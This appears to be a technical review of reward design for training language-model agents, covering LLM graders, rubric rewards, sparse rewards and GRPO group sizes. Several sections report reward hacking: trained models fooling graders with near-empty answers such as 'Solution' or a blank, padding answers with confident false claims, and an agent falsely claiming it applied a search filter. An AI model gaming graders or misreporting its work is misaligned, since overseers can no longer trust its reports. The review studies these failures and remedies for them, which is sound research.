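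In a harder test, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by four web agents at 351 tasks, ranging from online shopping to business software, and had six experts label them. A second expert relabelled some of the attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them, so even a perfect grader might not agree with the labels much more often than that.

None of the 12 graders tested reached a precision of 70%. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Its precision was 94.6% on basic tasks in business software but only 63.0% on longer tasks in the same software, so a designer should validate a grader on the kind of task it will grade. The benchmarks' own programmed checks made fewer false passes, with a precision of 83.8%, but missed 44% of the real successes. On one benchmark, experts found that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of the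 tasks. The GPT-4o grader passed 64.1% of them, and the programmed checks passed 30.8%.

All of these graders used models from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures will probably go out of date sooner than the kinds of mistake. In one case, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal put it in the cart and stopped, but the grader wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent opened the wrong product page but described it as the right one, and the grader repeated the agent's description.

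### Rare successes and false passes

As with tests, precision falls when successes are rare, so precision measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another. Beechey and colleagues' English results imply that about 60% of the attempts were successes, and that the grader passed about 90% of the successes and about 10% of the failures.

Now suppose a grader with the same error rates scores 1,000 rollouts by the bug-fixing agent, which succeeds 5% of the time. It passes 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so 68% of the 140 rewards go to failures. Precision has fallen from 93% to 32%, although the grader's error rates haven't changed.

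The GPT-4o grader in *AgentRewardBench* would do slightly worse. Experts judged about a quarter of attempts successful, on average, in the benchmarks for which Lù and colleagues give success rates by agent. If that was the rate in the whole collection, the grader passed about 12% of failed attempts. If only 5% of attempts succeeded, nearly three quarters of its rewards would go to failed ones.

The agent can still learn from such a grader if its errors are random, since a success is nine times as likely as a failure to earn a reward. But in a group of eight failures, the chance that at least one earns a reward rises to 57%, from 34% at the 5% false-pass rate used earlier.

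If 5% of attempts succeed and a grader passes 90% of those successes, it can pass only about 0.5% of failures for nine in ten rewards to go to real successes. Being reasonably confident of a rate that low takes about 600 labelled failures, even if the grader passes none of them. The English sample in *Darwin Mobile Agent* contained only about 60 failures, which leaves a plausible range of roughly 5 to 20% for the grader's false-pass rate.

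People can instead label only the attempts that the grader passes, since only these earn rewards. In the example above, that means labelling 140 rollouts instead of 1,000. A small sample of the rejected attempts is enough for a rough estimate of the false-fail rate. The designer can also start with easier tasks, so that a larger share of the rewards goes to real successes. At a success rate of 20%, that share is 69% with the same grader. Beechey and colleagues trained their agent on tasks it already completed some of the time, but they did this to give it something to learn from, not to limit false passes.

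### Training results on tasks without ground truth

Most of the training evidence comes from single answers to medical and scientific questions. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In one experiment, they trained it on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

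| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Single score | 23.9% |
| Single score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement comes from the reference answer, since just showing one to the single-score grader raised the result by almost 8 points. Rubrics written by a model with access to a reference answer did about as well as the physicians' rubrics, which could save money.

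HealthBench favours rubric training, however, because it scores answers with rubrics too. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models, so any bias it had could have raised both the reward and the result. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that needs no grader, the best rubric method's relative improvement over the single score was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The benefit therefore seems real but smaller than the HealthBench results suggest.

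Later work builds on this method. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the model, taken before this training, as the grader, so it needed no stronger model. It also estimated how much each token had contributed to the grader's verdict and divided the reward accordingly. On the research questions in ResearchQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65.9 with an ordinary rubric reward, 67.0 with a method that also uses the rubric to guide exploration, and 68.9 with the divided reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes another project that combined rubric rewards for open questions with automatic checks for questions with known answers. The combination worked better than either alone.

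In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined whether such gains are real. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. During training, they had three more capable models from different companies apply the same rubrics to the same answers.

With the weaker grader, the training reward rose steeply while the three models' scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% over the run in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter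 of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. Each configuration was run only once, but the share of wrong credits also grew in medical runs that used larger models with the weaker grader.

GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, also supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, before any training, it agreed with the majority of the three models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. Training against it still made the model worse in the long run.

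There is less evidence from agents. Gunjal and colleagues leave tool use and other agentic tasks to future work. Beechey and colleagues trained a phone agent on a grader's verdicts, and the agent's success rate rose on eight simple tasks, such as setting an alarm. But the success rate in their training curves appears to come from the same grader, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent completed the tasks.

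### How graders fail under training pressure

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the grader's biases and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The biases include a preference for long answers, for flattery and for answers that vouch for their own correctness. Averaging several scores reduces the noise but leaves the bias. An agent in training can raise its reward by improving its work or by increasing $B$, and the second is often easier.

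Researchers saw the same problem in earlier systems, where the reward came from a model trained on people's preferences. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared such a learned reward with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for real quality. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimizing the learned reward beyond a certain point lowered the gold reward. This is known as over-optimization, and because of it, a rising training reward does not justify further training.

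#### Near-empty answers

The crudest exploits are answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered them when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, passed them even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

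The researchers submitted ten near-empty answers to several graders. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" 90.5% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted it 40.1% of the time. On harder mathematics problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time.

Validation on ordinary answers would have missed this. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B both agreed closely with human judges on 500 such answers, with kappa scores of 0.90 and 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A validation set should therefore include answers that a normal agent would never submit but a trained one might, such as blank answers and openings with nothing after them.

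#### Longer answers and confident claims

Other exploits look like good work. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became much longer during training and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when grading with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

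The rubric was mostly at fault here. About 90% of its weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The researchers caution that this evidence is correlational, since they did not train with a rebalanced rubric.

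When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria that penalize common mistakes, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. This result is inconclusive. They suspect that their model-written penalties were too vague to work, and HealthBench gives about three quarters of its weight to things an answer should contain, so its score may not reflect any harm from removing the penalties.

An agent can also claim success it has not achieved. In one attempt that Lù and colleagues collected, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then said it had applied it, and the grader passed the attempt. Nobody had trained this agent against the grader. If training rewarded such false claims, the agent would learn to make them more often.

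### Remedies and the evidence for them

A stronger grader is the best-supported remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weaker grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one. But the stronger grader costs much more to run, and using it does not fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

Reference answers help, as the HealthBench results show, but they do not stop graders from passing near-empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest showing the grader only the reference and the agent's answer, without the question. On GSM8K, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-pass rate for near-empty answers from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a grader often needs the question to judge answers of this kind. The researchers therefore recommend the change only for mathematics.

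For agents, the designer can give the grader evidence from the environment. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, adding the full history raised agreement on English tasks by 9 percentage points. The benefit was smaller for web agents. Lù and colleagues found that a GPT-4o-mini grader had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, 62.1% with both the screenshot and the text version of the page, and 60.7% with neither, so each input is worth testing separately. When a program can verify part of the result, such as whether a filter is active, the program's output is better evidence than the agent's description.

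Adversarial training data can close a known loophole. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to a grader's 160,000 ordinary training examples. The 7-billion-parameter grader then passed near-empty answers at most 2.9% of the time, even though none of the test phrases appeared in the new data. It agreed with human judges as closely as GPT-4o did. The researchers tested only this family of exploits, so a different one would require new examples.

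Grading an attempt several times has mixed results. Kwok and colleagues raised their grader's accuracy on pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts from 74.7% to 77.5% by averaging 16 evaluations. Combining three separate criteria (whether the attempt met the specification, produced the right output and avoided errors) reached 78.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single criterion. But repeated evaluation does not remove a grader's bias. When Zhao and colleagues had graders reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's false-pass rate on GSM8K rose from 87.6% to 95.5%.

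Graders based on different models might correct each other's biases, and *RubricArmor* lists combining several reward models among the standard defences against over-optimization. But combining graders will not correct weaknesses they share. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

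Designers can also change the rubric during training, so that the agent has no fixed target to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a simple version that ignores a random part of each rubric at every step. A stronger grader scored the trained models up to 3% higher on a hard subset of HealthBench and up to 7% higher on ResearchQA. Leaving out 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. Other methods write new criteria as the agent's behaviour changes, for example by comparing pairs of its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such updates as a next step but did not test them. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training begins, which can be combined with later changes.

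When none of this is enough, the designer can stop training early. The training reward doesn't show when to stop, since in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs it was highest at or near the end even when quality had peaked long before. They propose a signal that needs no outside grader. At intervals, they put the rubric into the model's prompt, collect ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. If this gap shrinks, the model has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the three reference models' scores peaked, so a designer could use it to decide which version of the model to keep.

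## Training on the final result alone: when a sparse reward is enough

The simplest reward for the bug-fixing agent is 1 if its patch passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The agent can't earn this sparse reward with half-finished work. Whether the agent can learn from the reward depends largely on how often it already succeeds, and success becomes much rarer as tasks get longer.

### How success falls with length

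Suppose an agent gets each turn right 93% of the time, regardless of what happened before, and a single wrong turn ruins the attempt. Its chance of completing a 40-turn task is 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5.5%, which is close to the bug-fixing agent's base success rate. Over 80 turns, the chance falls to 0.3%, about 18 times lower.

This model underestimates the success rate, because real agents can notice a mistake and undo it. But it may explain why learning can speed up once it has begun. If training raises reliability from 93% to 96% per turn, success over 40 turns rises from 5.5% to about 20%.

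*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a theoretical study of multi-stage processes, uses similar arithmetic to criticize rewards that add up correct steps. A 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step averages 99 correct steps, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the result, a reward that counts correct steps gives most failed attempts a nearly perfect score, a problem that a sparse reward avoids.

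### How large a group has to be

GRPO can learn only from informative groups, whose rewards differ. If each of n rollouts succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability $p^n$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of an informative group is what remains:

$$P_{\text{inf}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

Pu and colleagues call this a task's signal coverage. For the bug-fixing agent, with p = 5%, a group of eight fails completely 66% of the time and is informative 34% of the time. A group of 32 is informative 81% of the time.

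When p is small, $p^n$ is negligible. Setting $1-(1-p)^n$ equal to a target coverage $c$ and solving for n gives the group size:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Base success rate (p) | Informative groups, n = 8 | Informative groups, n = 32 | Group size for 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% | 8 |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 32 |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 161 |
| 0.3% | 2% | 9% | 536 |

A larger group is a realistic solution at a 5% success rate, but at 1%, a single update already takes 161 rollouts of one task. A task that the agent solves 99% of the time also produces as few informative groups as one it solves 1% of the time.

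The designer should apply the formula to individual tasks or narrow bands of difficulty, because an average can be badly misleading. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided 3,200 software-engineering tasks by difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, their 8-billion-parameter model solved 99.4% of the 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of the 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones. The average is about 11%, which implies that 60% of groups of eight would be informative. Applying the formula to each level separately and combining the results gives less than 3%.

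Estimating a low p also takes more than a few attempts. If p = 5%, all eight rollouts of a task will fail about two times in three. Pu and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate of the hardest tasks in a pilot and treating the resulting group size as a rough minimum.

### CANOPY: larger groups with an unchanged reward

Pu and colleagues argue that the progress rewards many researchers add when successes are rare are often unnecessary. In their view, sparse rewards seem to fail on long tasks because developers use too few rollouts per task and let the model drift during training. Their method, CANOPY, addresses both problems without changing the reward.

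One experiment trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 90 AppWorld tasks without demonstrations. At each of 90 training steps, the model attempted every task 32 times, for 259,200 rollouts in total. A rollout could last up to 50 turns and averaged 42.5. It earned a reward of 1 if it passed every hidden test and 0 otherwise.

Training on so few tasks risks making the model repeat the same patterns and stop discovering new solutions. To limit this, the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities (a KL penalty). They used each batch of rollouts for only one update, so the model always learned from its own current behaviour. They also gave equal weight to every token the agent wrote. Averaging within each rollout first would have given less weight to tokens in long rollouts, including those in which the agent recovered from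 an error.

The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over four evaluation runs. Test-Challenge includes applications that were absent from training.

| Model and turn limit | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, 100 turns | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| After training, 50 turns | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| After training, 100 turns | 83.2% | 66.1% |

Raising the turn limit after training helped most on the hardest tasks and the unfamiliar applications. In February 2026, the researchers submitted a single run to AppWorld's public leaderboard, which scored 86.9% and 67.6% and took first place. The next-best trained model they list, which also started from Qwen3-14B, had scored 75.2% and 58.5%.

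The training did more than make the model consistent at tasks it could already sometimes solve. Given four attempts at each Test-Normal task, the original model solved 58.9% at least once, far below the trained model's average on a single attempt. However, the original model might have solved many more tasks with a few hundred attempts.

Pu and colleagues then applied the same principles to software repair. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks from 1,667 code repositories, none of which appear in SWE-bench Verified. Because these rollouts took more compute, they reduced the group size to 16. They also increased the KL penalty a hundredfold and introduced the −0.2 reward for rollouts that produced nothing to test, so the reward was no longer purely 1 or 0. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a higher limit on turns and text. The approach therefore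 worked in a second domain, but the researchers did not test which of its parts mattered there.

On AppWorld they did, by retraining the model with one setting changed at a time:

| Change to the method | Test-Normal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – |
| Reward equal to the share of tests passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 |
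| No KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so Pu and colleagues could not measure how much results vary between runs. They estimate the standard error from evaluation at about half a point. The two largest differences are probably real, but the 1.8-point loss from partial credit could easily be due to chance, and Pu and colleagues call it suggestive.

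Removing the hardest tasks made results worse, whereas the developers of LOOP, an earlier AppWorld agent, had left such tasks out because they considered them harmful. Pu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to group size. In their run with groups of 32, the hardest tasks remained informative long after the agent had mastered the easier ones.

### Does group size explain the result?

The run with groups of eight kept the same number of tasks and training steps, so it used only a quarter of the rollouts. The 16.4-point loss therefore combines the effects of smaller groups and much less experience. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this and call a comparison with equal numbers of rollouts the most important missing check on their central claim.

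The coverage formula gives a reason to take this gap seriously. At p = 5%, getting one informative group takes about 24 rollouts (8/0.34) with groups of eight and about 40 (32/0.81) with groups of 32. The 2,880 rollouts in one CANOPY training step would yield about 121 informative groups if divided into groups of eight, compared with about 73 if divided into groups of 32.

If 32 attempts at one task are split into four groups of eight, the agent still has an 81% chance of learning something from the task, because a single success makes at least one group informative. For a hard task, that chance depends on the total number of attempts, however the designer groups them.

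Larger groups may still make better use of successes because they depend less often on a single one. If only one of a group's $n$ attempts succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so half of the group's total weight rests on one attempt that may have succeeded by luck. At p = 5%, this happens in 83% of the informative groups of eight and 40% of the informative groups of 32. However, a lone success has a larger advantage in the bigger group (5.6 instead of 2.6), so sudden, large updates can still occur.

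Rare success also stopped being a problem fairly early in this experiment. With the 50-turn limit, the untrained model already completed 22.8% of Test-Normal tasks, and groups in which every attempt failed disappeared from training after about ten steps. From then on, the uninformative groups were those in which every attempt succeeded. Some of the benefit of 32 attempts may therefore have come from finding occasional failures on tasks the agent had nearly mastered.

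Pu and colleagues argue that partial credit compensates for small groups, but they tested it only with groups of 32, where their argument predicts little benefit. Testing both rewards with groups of eight would show whether partial credit helps when rollouts are scarce. TEV, covered in the next section, reached the opposite conclusion about rewarding progress. CANOPY is good evidence that a sparse reward can be enough for tasks of about 40 turns, given an agent that sometimes succeeds and a large budget, but the evidence that group size is the reason is weaker.

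### Remedies that leave the reward unchanged

If p is too low for any feasible group size, the designer can use the available rollouts more selectively or help the agent succeed more often.

With resampling, the learner discards groups whose rewards are all equal and draws new ones until the batch is full, as in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Every update then uses a full batch of informative groups, but the discarded rollouts still take compute. With groups of eight, filling one place in the batch takes about 3 groups when the success rate p is 5% and about 13 when it is 1%. The batch also fills up with tasks of medium difficulty, and a task on which every attempt fails never enters it.

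Starting with easier or shorter tasks raises p directly. An agent with 93% reliability per turn completes a 10-turn task 48% of the time, so even a group of four is informative 87% of the time. If practice on short tasks raises reliability to 96% and the improvement carries over to longer tasks, which is uncertain, the agent will complete 40-turn tasks about 20% of the time, and groups of eight will usually be informative. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO on a mixture of tasks raised success on the hard ones from 0.2% to 6.4%. Some of that gain may have come from practice on other tasks, but the experiment did not separate this from the effect of rare successes on the hard tasks. The designer should bring the hard tasks back once the agent can sometimes solve them, since CANOPY did 6 points worse when they were removed for good.

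A third remedy is to train the agent on demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. Hou and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, attempt each of their 3,200 training tasks once, and trained smaller models to imitate the successful attempts. They compared this with several alternatives on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions that require searching through documents. The scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

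| Training method | SWE-bench, 8B model | SWE-bench, 9B model | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B model | BrowseComp-Plus, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 53.2 | 16.4 | 42.5 |
| GRPO alone | 15.9 | 58.4 | 20.2 | 46.2 |
| Demonstrations alone | 21.5 | 57.9 | 24.2 | 48.2 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 24.4 | 59.9 | 26.7 | 49.4 |
| GRPO with full solutions for failed groups (ReLIFT) | 19.7 | 59.1 | 23.5 | 47.6 |
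| GRPO with short guided segments (SPLICE) | 25.7 | 61.2 | 29.3 | 50.7 |

Demonstrations followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone in every column, by far the most for the weaker 8B model. Most of that improvement came from imitation. GRPO added 3.7 to 5.2 points when it started from the original model, but only 1.2 to 2.9 points after the demonstrations. These results show that a designer with access to a stronger model can often get more from copying its successes than from waiting for a weak agent to succeed on its own, but not that demonstrations made the sparse reward itself more useful.

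Demonstrations take a lot of effort to produce for tasks that last many turns, and many of them show the agent things it can already do. Guided rollouts use the stronger model only where the agent fails. In the simplest form, the agent starts partway through a known solution. If 30 of 40 turns are already done, the agent with 93% reliability per turn completes the remaining 10 turns 48% of the time, and the final reward needs no change.

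SPLICE, Hou and colleagues' own method, builds such help from the agent's failed attempts. When every rollout in a group fails, the stronger model reads one of them, picks a point at which to resume it, and writes three short continuations from there. The agent then tries to finish the task three times after each continuation, and the ordinary execution check scores these nine attempts. SPLICE discards any continuation that never led to success and trains the agent to imitate the others, giving more weight to those that succeeded more often. All other groups go through GRPO as usual.

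In one example, an error occurred when a program saved an empty array. All the agent's attempts to fix it failed. SPLICE selected an attempt in which the agent had fixed the reported case but not the underlying function. The stronger model resumed that attempt after 20 turns, before the agent had changed any of the project's code, and wrote three continuations. The agent made three attempts from each continuation and succeeded in zero, one and three of them, respectively. SPLICE dropped the first continuation and gave the other two weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

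On training tasks that the 8B model had initially failed, SPLICE raised the later success rate to 18.9%, compared with 8.1% for GRPO alone and 15.9% for ReLIFT, which requests a complete solution from the stronger model whenever a group of attempts fails. ReLIFT's full solutions succeeded more often than SPLICE's guided attempts (55.1% against 30.7% of requests), but the agent learned less from them. A likely reason is that SPLICE's short segments start from situations the agent gets into.

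Checking the segments also mattered. When Hou and colleagues trained the agent on one unchecked continuation per failed group, its SWE-bench Verified score fell from 25.7% to 21.2%. SPLICE also needed 17.5% fewer turns from the stronger model than ReLIFT, although the agent's extra attempts could take a long time in a slow environment. SPLICE still depends on a stronger model that can make progress where the agent fails, and there may be no such model for the hardest tasks.

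### What statistical theory says about outcome and step rewards

The remedies above are designed around the fact that a final reward contains less information than a reward for every step. The effect of this loss can be studied mathematically, and it depends on what the training data already contain.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed collection of rollouts labelled only with their total rewards. Their method fits a model of the step rewards so that its predictions add up to the recorded totals. The learner then uses the predicted step rewards as if someone had measured them. With N rollouts of H steps each, the error in estimating how good a policy is grows no faster than

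$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and C measures coverage. The penalty for having only total rewards is therefore at most polynomial in the number of steps, where many researchers had expected an exponential one.

The coverage term C measures how much more often the policy under evaluation produces any combination of state and action than the policy that collected the data, taking the largest ratio across all combinations. (This is different from the signal coverage of a group.) For example, suppose the data-collecting policy fills in a form with 40 yes-or-no fields at random. If the state records only which field comes next, C is 2 for a policy that always answers correctly, because half of the collected forms have the right answer in any given field. But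 a completely correct form appears only once in 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, attempts. Jia and colleagues' result depends on C rather than on the much larger ratio for whole forms.

A language agent may not benefit from this difference. Its state is usually the whole history of the rollout, so two agents that reach the same situation by different routes are in different states. Jia and colleagues note that when states are token histories, their coverage measure essentially becomes a ratio between whole rollouts, which can grow exponentially with length. Their guarantee is much stronger in environments where a short description of the current situation, such as which field of the form comes next, can serve as the state.

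The same paper also connects the two kinds of reward. A designer who can run many attempts from an intermediate point can use their final results to estimate how much a step raised or lowered the chance of success, which is called the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage preserves the best policy. Rewarding the expected final result after each step, without subtracting what was expected before it, can favour a worse policy.

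Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more precisely how many extra rollouts are needed when each has only one label. When the goal is the sum of the step rewards, reaching a given accuracy takes on the order of H⁴ rollouts, where H is the number of steps in each rollout. With a label for every step, the known lower limit is of order H³. The extra factor of H, which is 40 at 40 steps before any constants, remains even in a simple environment with two actions per step and no randomness, so it comes from the missing labels alone.

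Their second result covers a setting closer to a sparse reward for a bug fix. If a rollout earns 1 only when every step succeeds, some problems require on the order of 2ᴴ rollouts, even when C is no more than 2. In the form example, a learner that sees only whether the whole form is correct gets almost all zeros, and a zero doesn't show which fields are wrong. For 40 steps, Ren and Xie's bound implies that the learner needs about 275 billion rollouts to be sure of even moderate performance. Real tasks are usually easier, since many patches can fix a bug and the agent doesn't start by acting at random.

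*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, gives a milder estimate for a different problem, training a verifier to check chains of reasoning. It calculates that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about H/ln H, where H is the number of steps. That factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The estimate applies only if the steps are not redundant. If the designer cannot confirm this, the thesis recommends treating outcome labels as equally efficient.

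Emadi considers how far back a final result can reveal whether a particular step was good. In this model, the difference that a good or bad step makes shrinks by a constant factor η at each later step, as different situations lead to similar ones. With N observed outcomes and an initial difference of size Δ², a learner can evaluate steps up to about

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(N\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

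steps before the end. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, this critical horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Collecting more rollouts helps slowly, since doubling their number adds fewer than seven steps even in the first case. Running many attempts in parallel helps even less if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of attempts is worth more than ten independent ones.

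This limit applies to judging individual steps, which GRPO does not attempt when it gives all turns of a rollout the same advantage. CANOPY's success on rollouts of more than 40 turns therefore doesn't contradict Emadi's result. An agent can become more successful by repeating whole attempts that worked, even if it also learns some useless steps.

None of these results removes the need to find a success first. Jia and colleagues, like Ren and Xie, assume that someone has already collected data in which good actions are reasonably common. An agent in training has to produce that data itself. On average, it needs 20 rollouts for one success at p = 5% and about 333 at p = 0.3%, however efficiently it then learns from that success. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that collect their own data, and identifies problems that are easy with feedback at every step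 but fundamentally harder with a final reward alone. Step rewards help in such cases only if the agent reaches some of the steps that earn them. If it doesn't, a designer without demonstrations or a stronger model can reward novelty to widen the search.

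## Adding rewards for intermediate progress

When the bug-fixing agent fails, it has often done part of the job. One rollout may have reproduced the bug and opened the right file, while another spent all 40 turns in the wrong folder. A sparse reward gives both 0. A dense reward can score the first one higher, so the agent can still learn from a group in which every rollout fails. But the designer has to decide what counts as progress, and the agent will pursue whatever the designer chose.

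### Where a progress score can come from

The easiest progress score to compute is the share of hidden tests that pass. It needs no new code, but it can be a very poor measure of progress. Suppose seven of the ten tests are regression tests, which pass before the agent does anything. An agent that changes nothing then scores 0.7. An agent that makes one of the other three tests pass but breaks two regression tests scores 0.6, so GRPO would reinforce doing nothing. The designer can avoid this by counting only the tests that failed at the start, and crediting them only if the regression tests still pass.

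*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) adds the objection that the share of tests passed reflects only what the final tests examine. An agent that has found the cause of the bug but not yet written a patch scores the same as one that has found nothing. Checked milestones fill this gap by using a program to look for particular states on the way to the goal. *SWE-MILE*, for example, rewards the agent for inspecting relevant files. However, someone has to choose the milestones, and a poor choice withholds credit from an agent that solves the task by another route.

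The labels for training a process reward model can come from three sources. People can mark each step as good or bad, but this is slow, and the errors in PRM800K show that even careful labeling is unreliable.

Monte Carlo labels come from the agent's own results. For example, the designer copies the environment after turn 12 and lets the agent finish the task eight times from there. If three of these attempts succeed, the label is 3/8, or 0.375. Nobody has to judge the step, but the labels are noisy and take a lot of compute. Labelling every turn of one 40-turn rollout takes as many turns as 156 more rollouts. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time from a given point, its label will usually be 0.

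Temporal-difference labels need no extra rollouts. The model predicts the chance of success after every turn, and training moves each prediction towards the next one. If the model predicts 0.2 after turn 12 and 0.6 after turn 13, training raises the turn 12 prediction. Only the last prediction is trained directly on the actual result. In the simplest version, the effect of that result spreads back one turn at a time over many updates, and an error in a late prediction also spreads to earlier ones.

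A language model can also grade each turn without special training. Kwok and colleagues tested whether such grades help an agent choose its actions by having the agent propose several actions at every step and the grader pick one. When the number of proposals rose from one to nine, success increased from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. The grades therefore contain information about which action is better. But the agent never trained on them, so it had no chance to learn to exploit them. Grading every turn also takes many more model calls than grading only the finished rollout.

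Finally, a critic can use information the agent never receives, such as the original fix or the hidden tests. If the fix changes one function, a critic with access to it can easily identify opening that function's file as a good step. The agent does not need the critic after training, so it can still work on bugs that nobody has fixed. However, the critic may give a good solution a low score just because it differs from the original fix.

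### Better credit without a new reward

These scores can all add information that the final result does not contain, whereas credit-assignment methods divide the final result more carefully among the turns. Zhang's survey treats the two separately. It covers 56 papers on credit assignment and 13 on related subjects, including reward shaping (adding rewards to guide learning).

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a credit-assignment method that builds on GRPO. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, describe how it works. The learner looks for states that several rollouts of the same task have visited, which it uses as anchors. At each anchor state $s$, it compares what the rollouts went on to earn. The advantage of turn $t$ in rollout $i$ is

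$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{rollout}} + \omega\,\frac{G_{i,t} - \mu_s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $A_i^{\text{rollout}}$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, $G_{i,t}$ is the return from that turn on, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these returns at the anchor, and $\omega$ is a weight.

Suppose three of the bug-fixing agent's four rollouts reach the same point, with the faulty file open and the same error message on the screen. One then passes, and the other two fail. With no discounting, their returns are 1, 0 and 0, so the successful rollout's next action gets an extra advantage of $+1.41\omega$, and the other two actions get $-0.71\omega$. The agent learns to prefer the successful rollout's action at this point, although the reward is still 1 for a fix and 0 for anything else.

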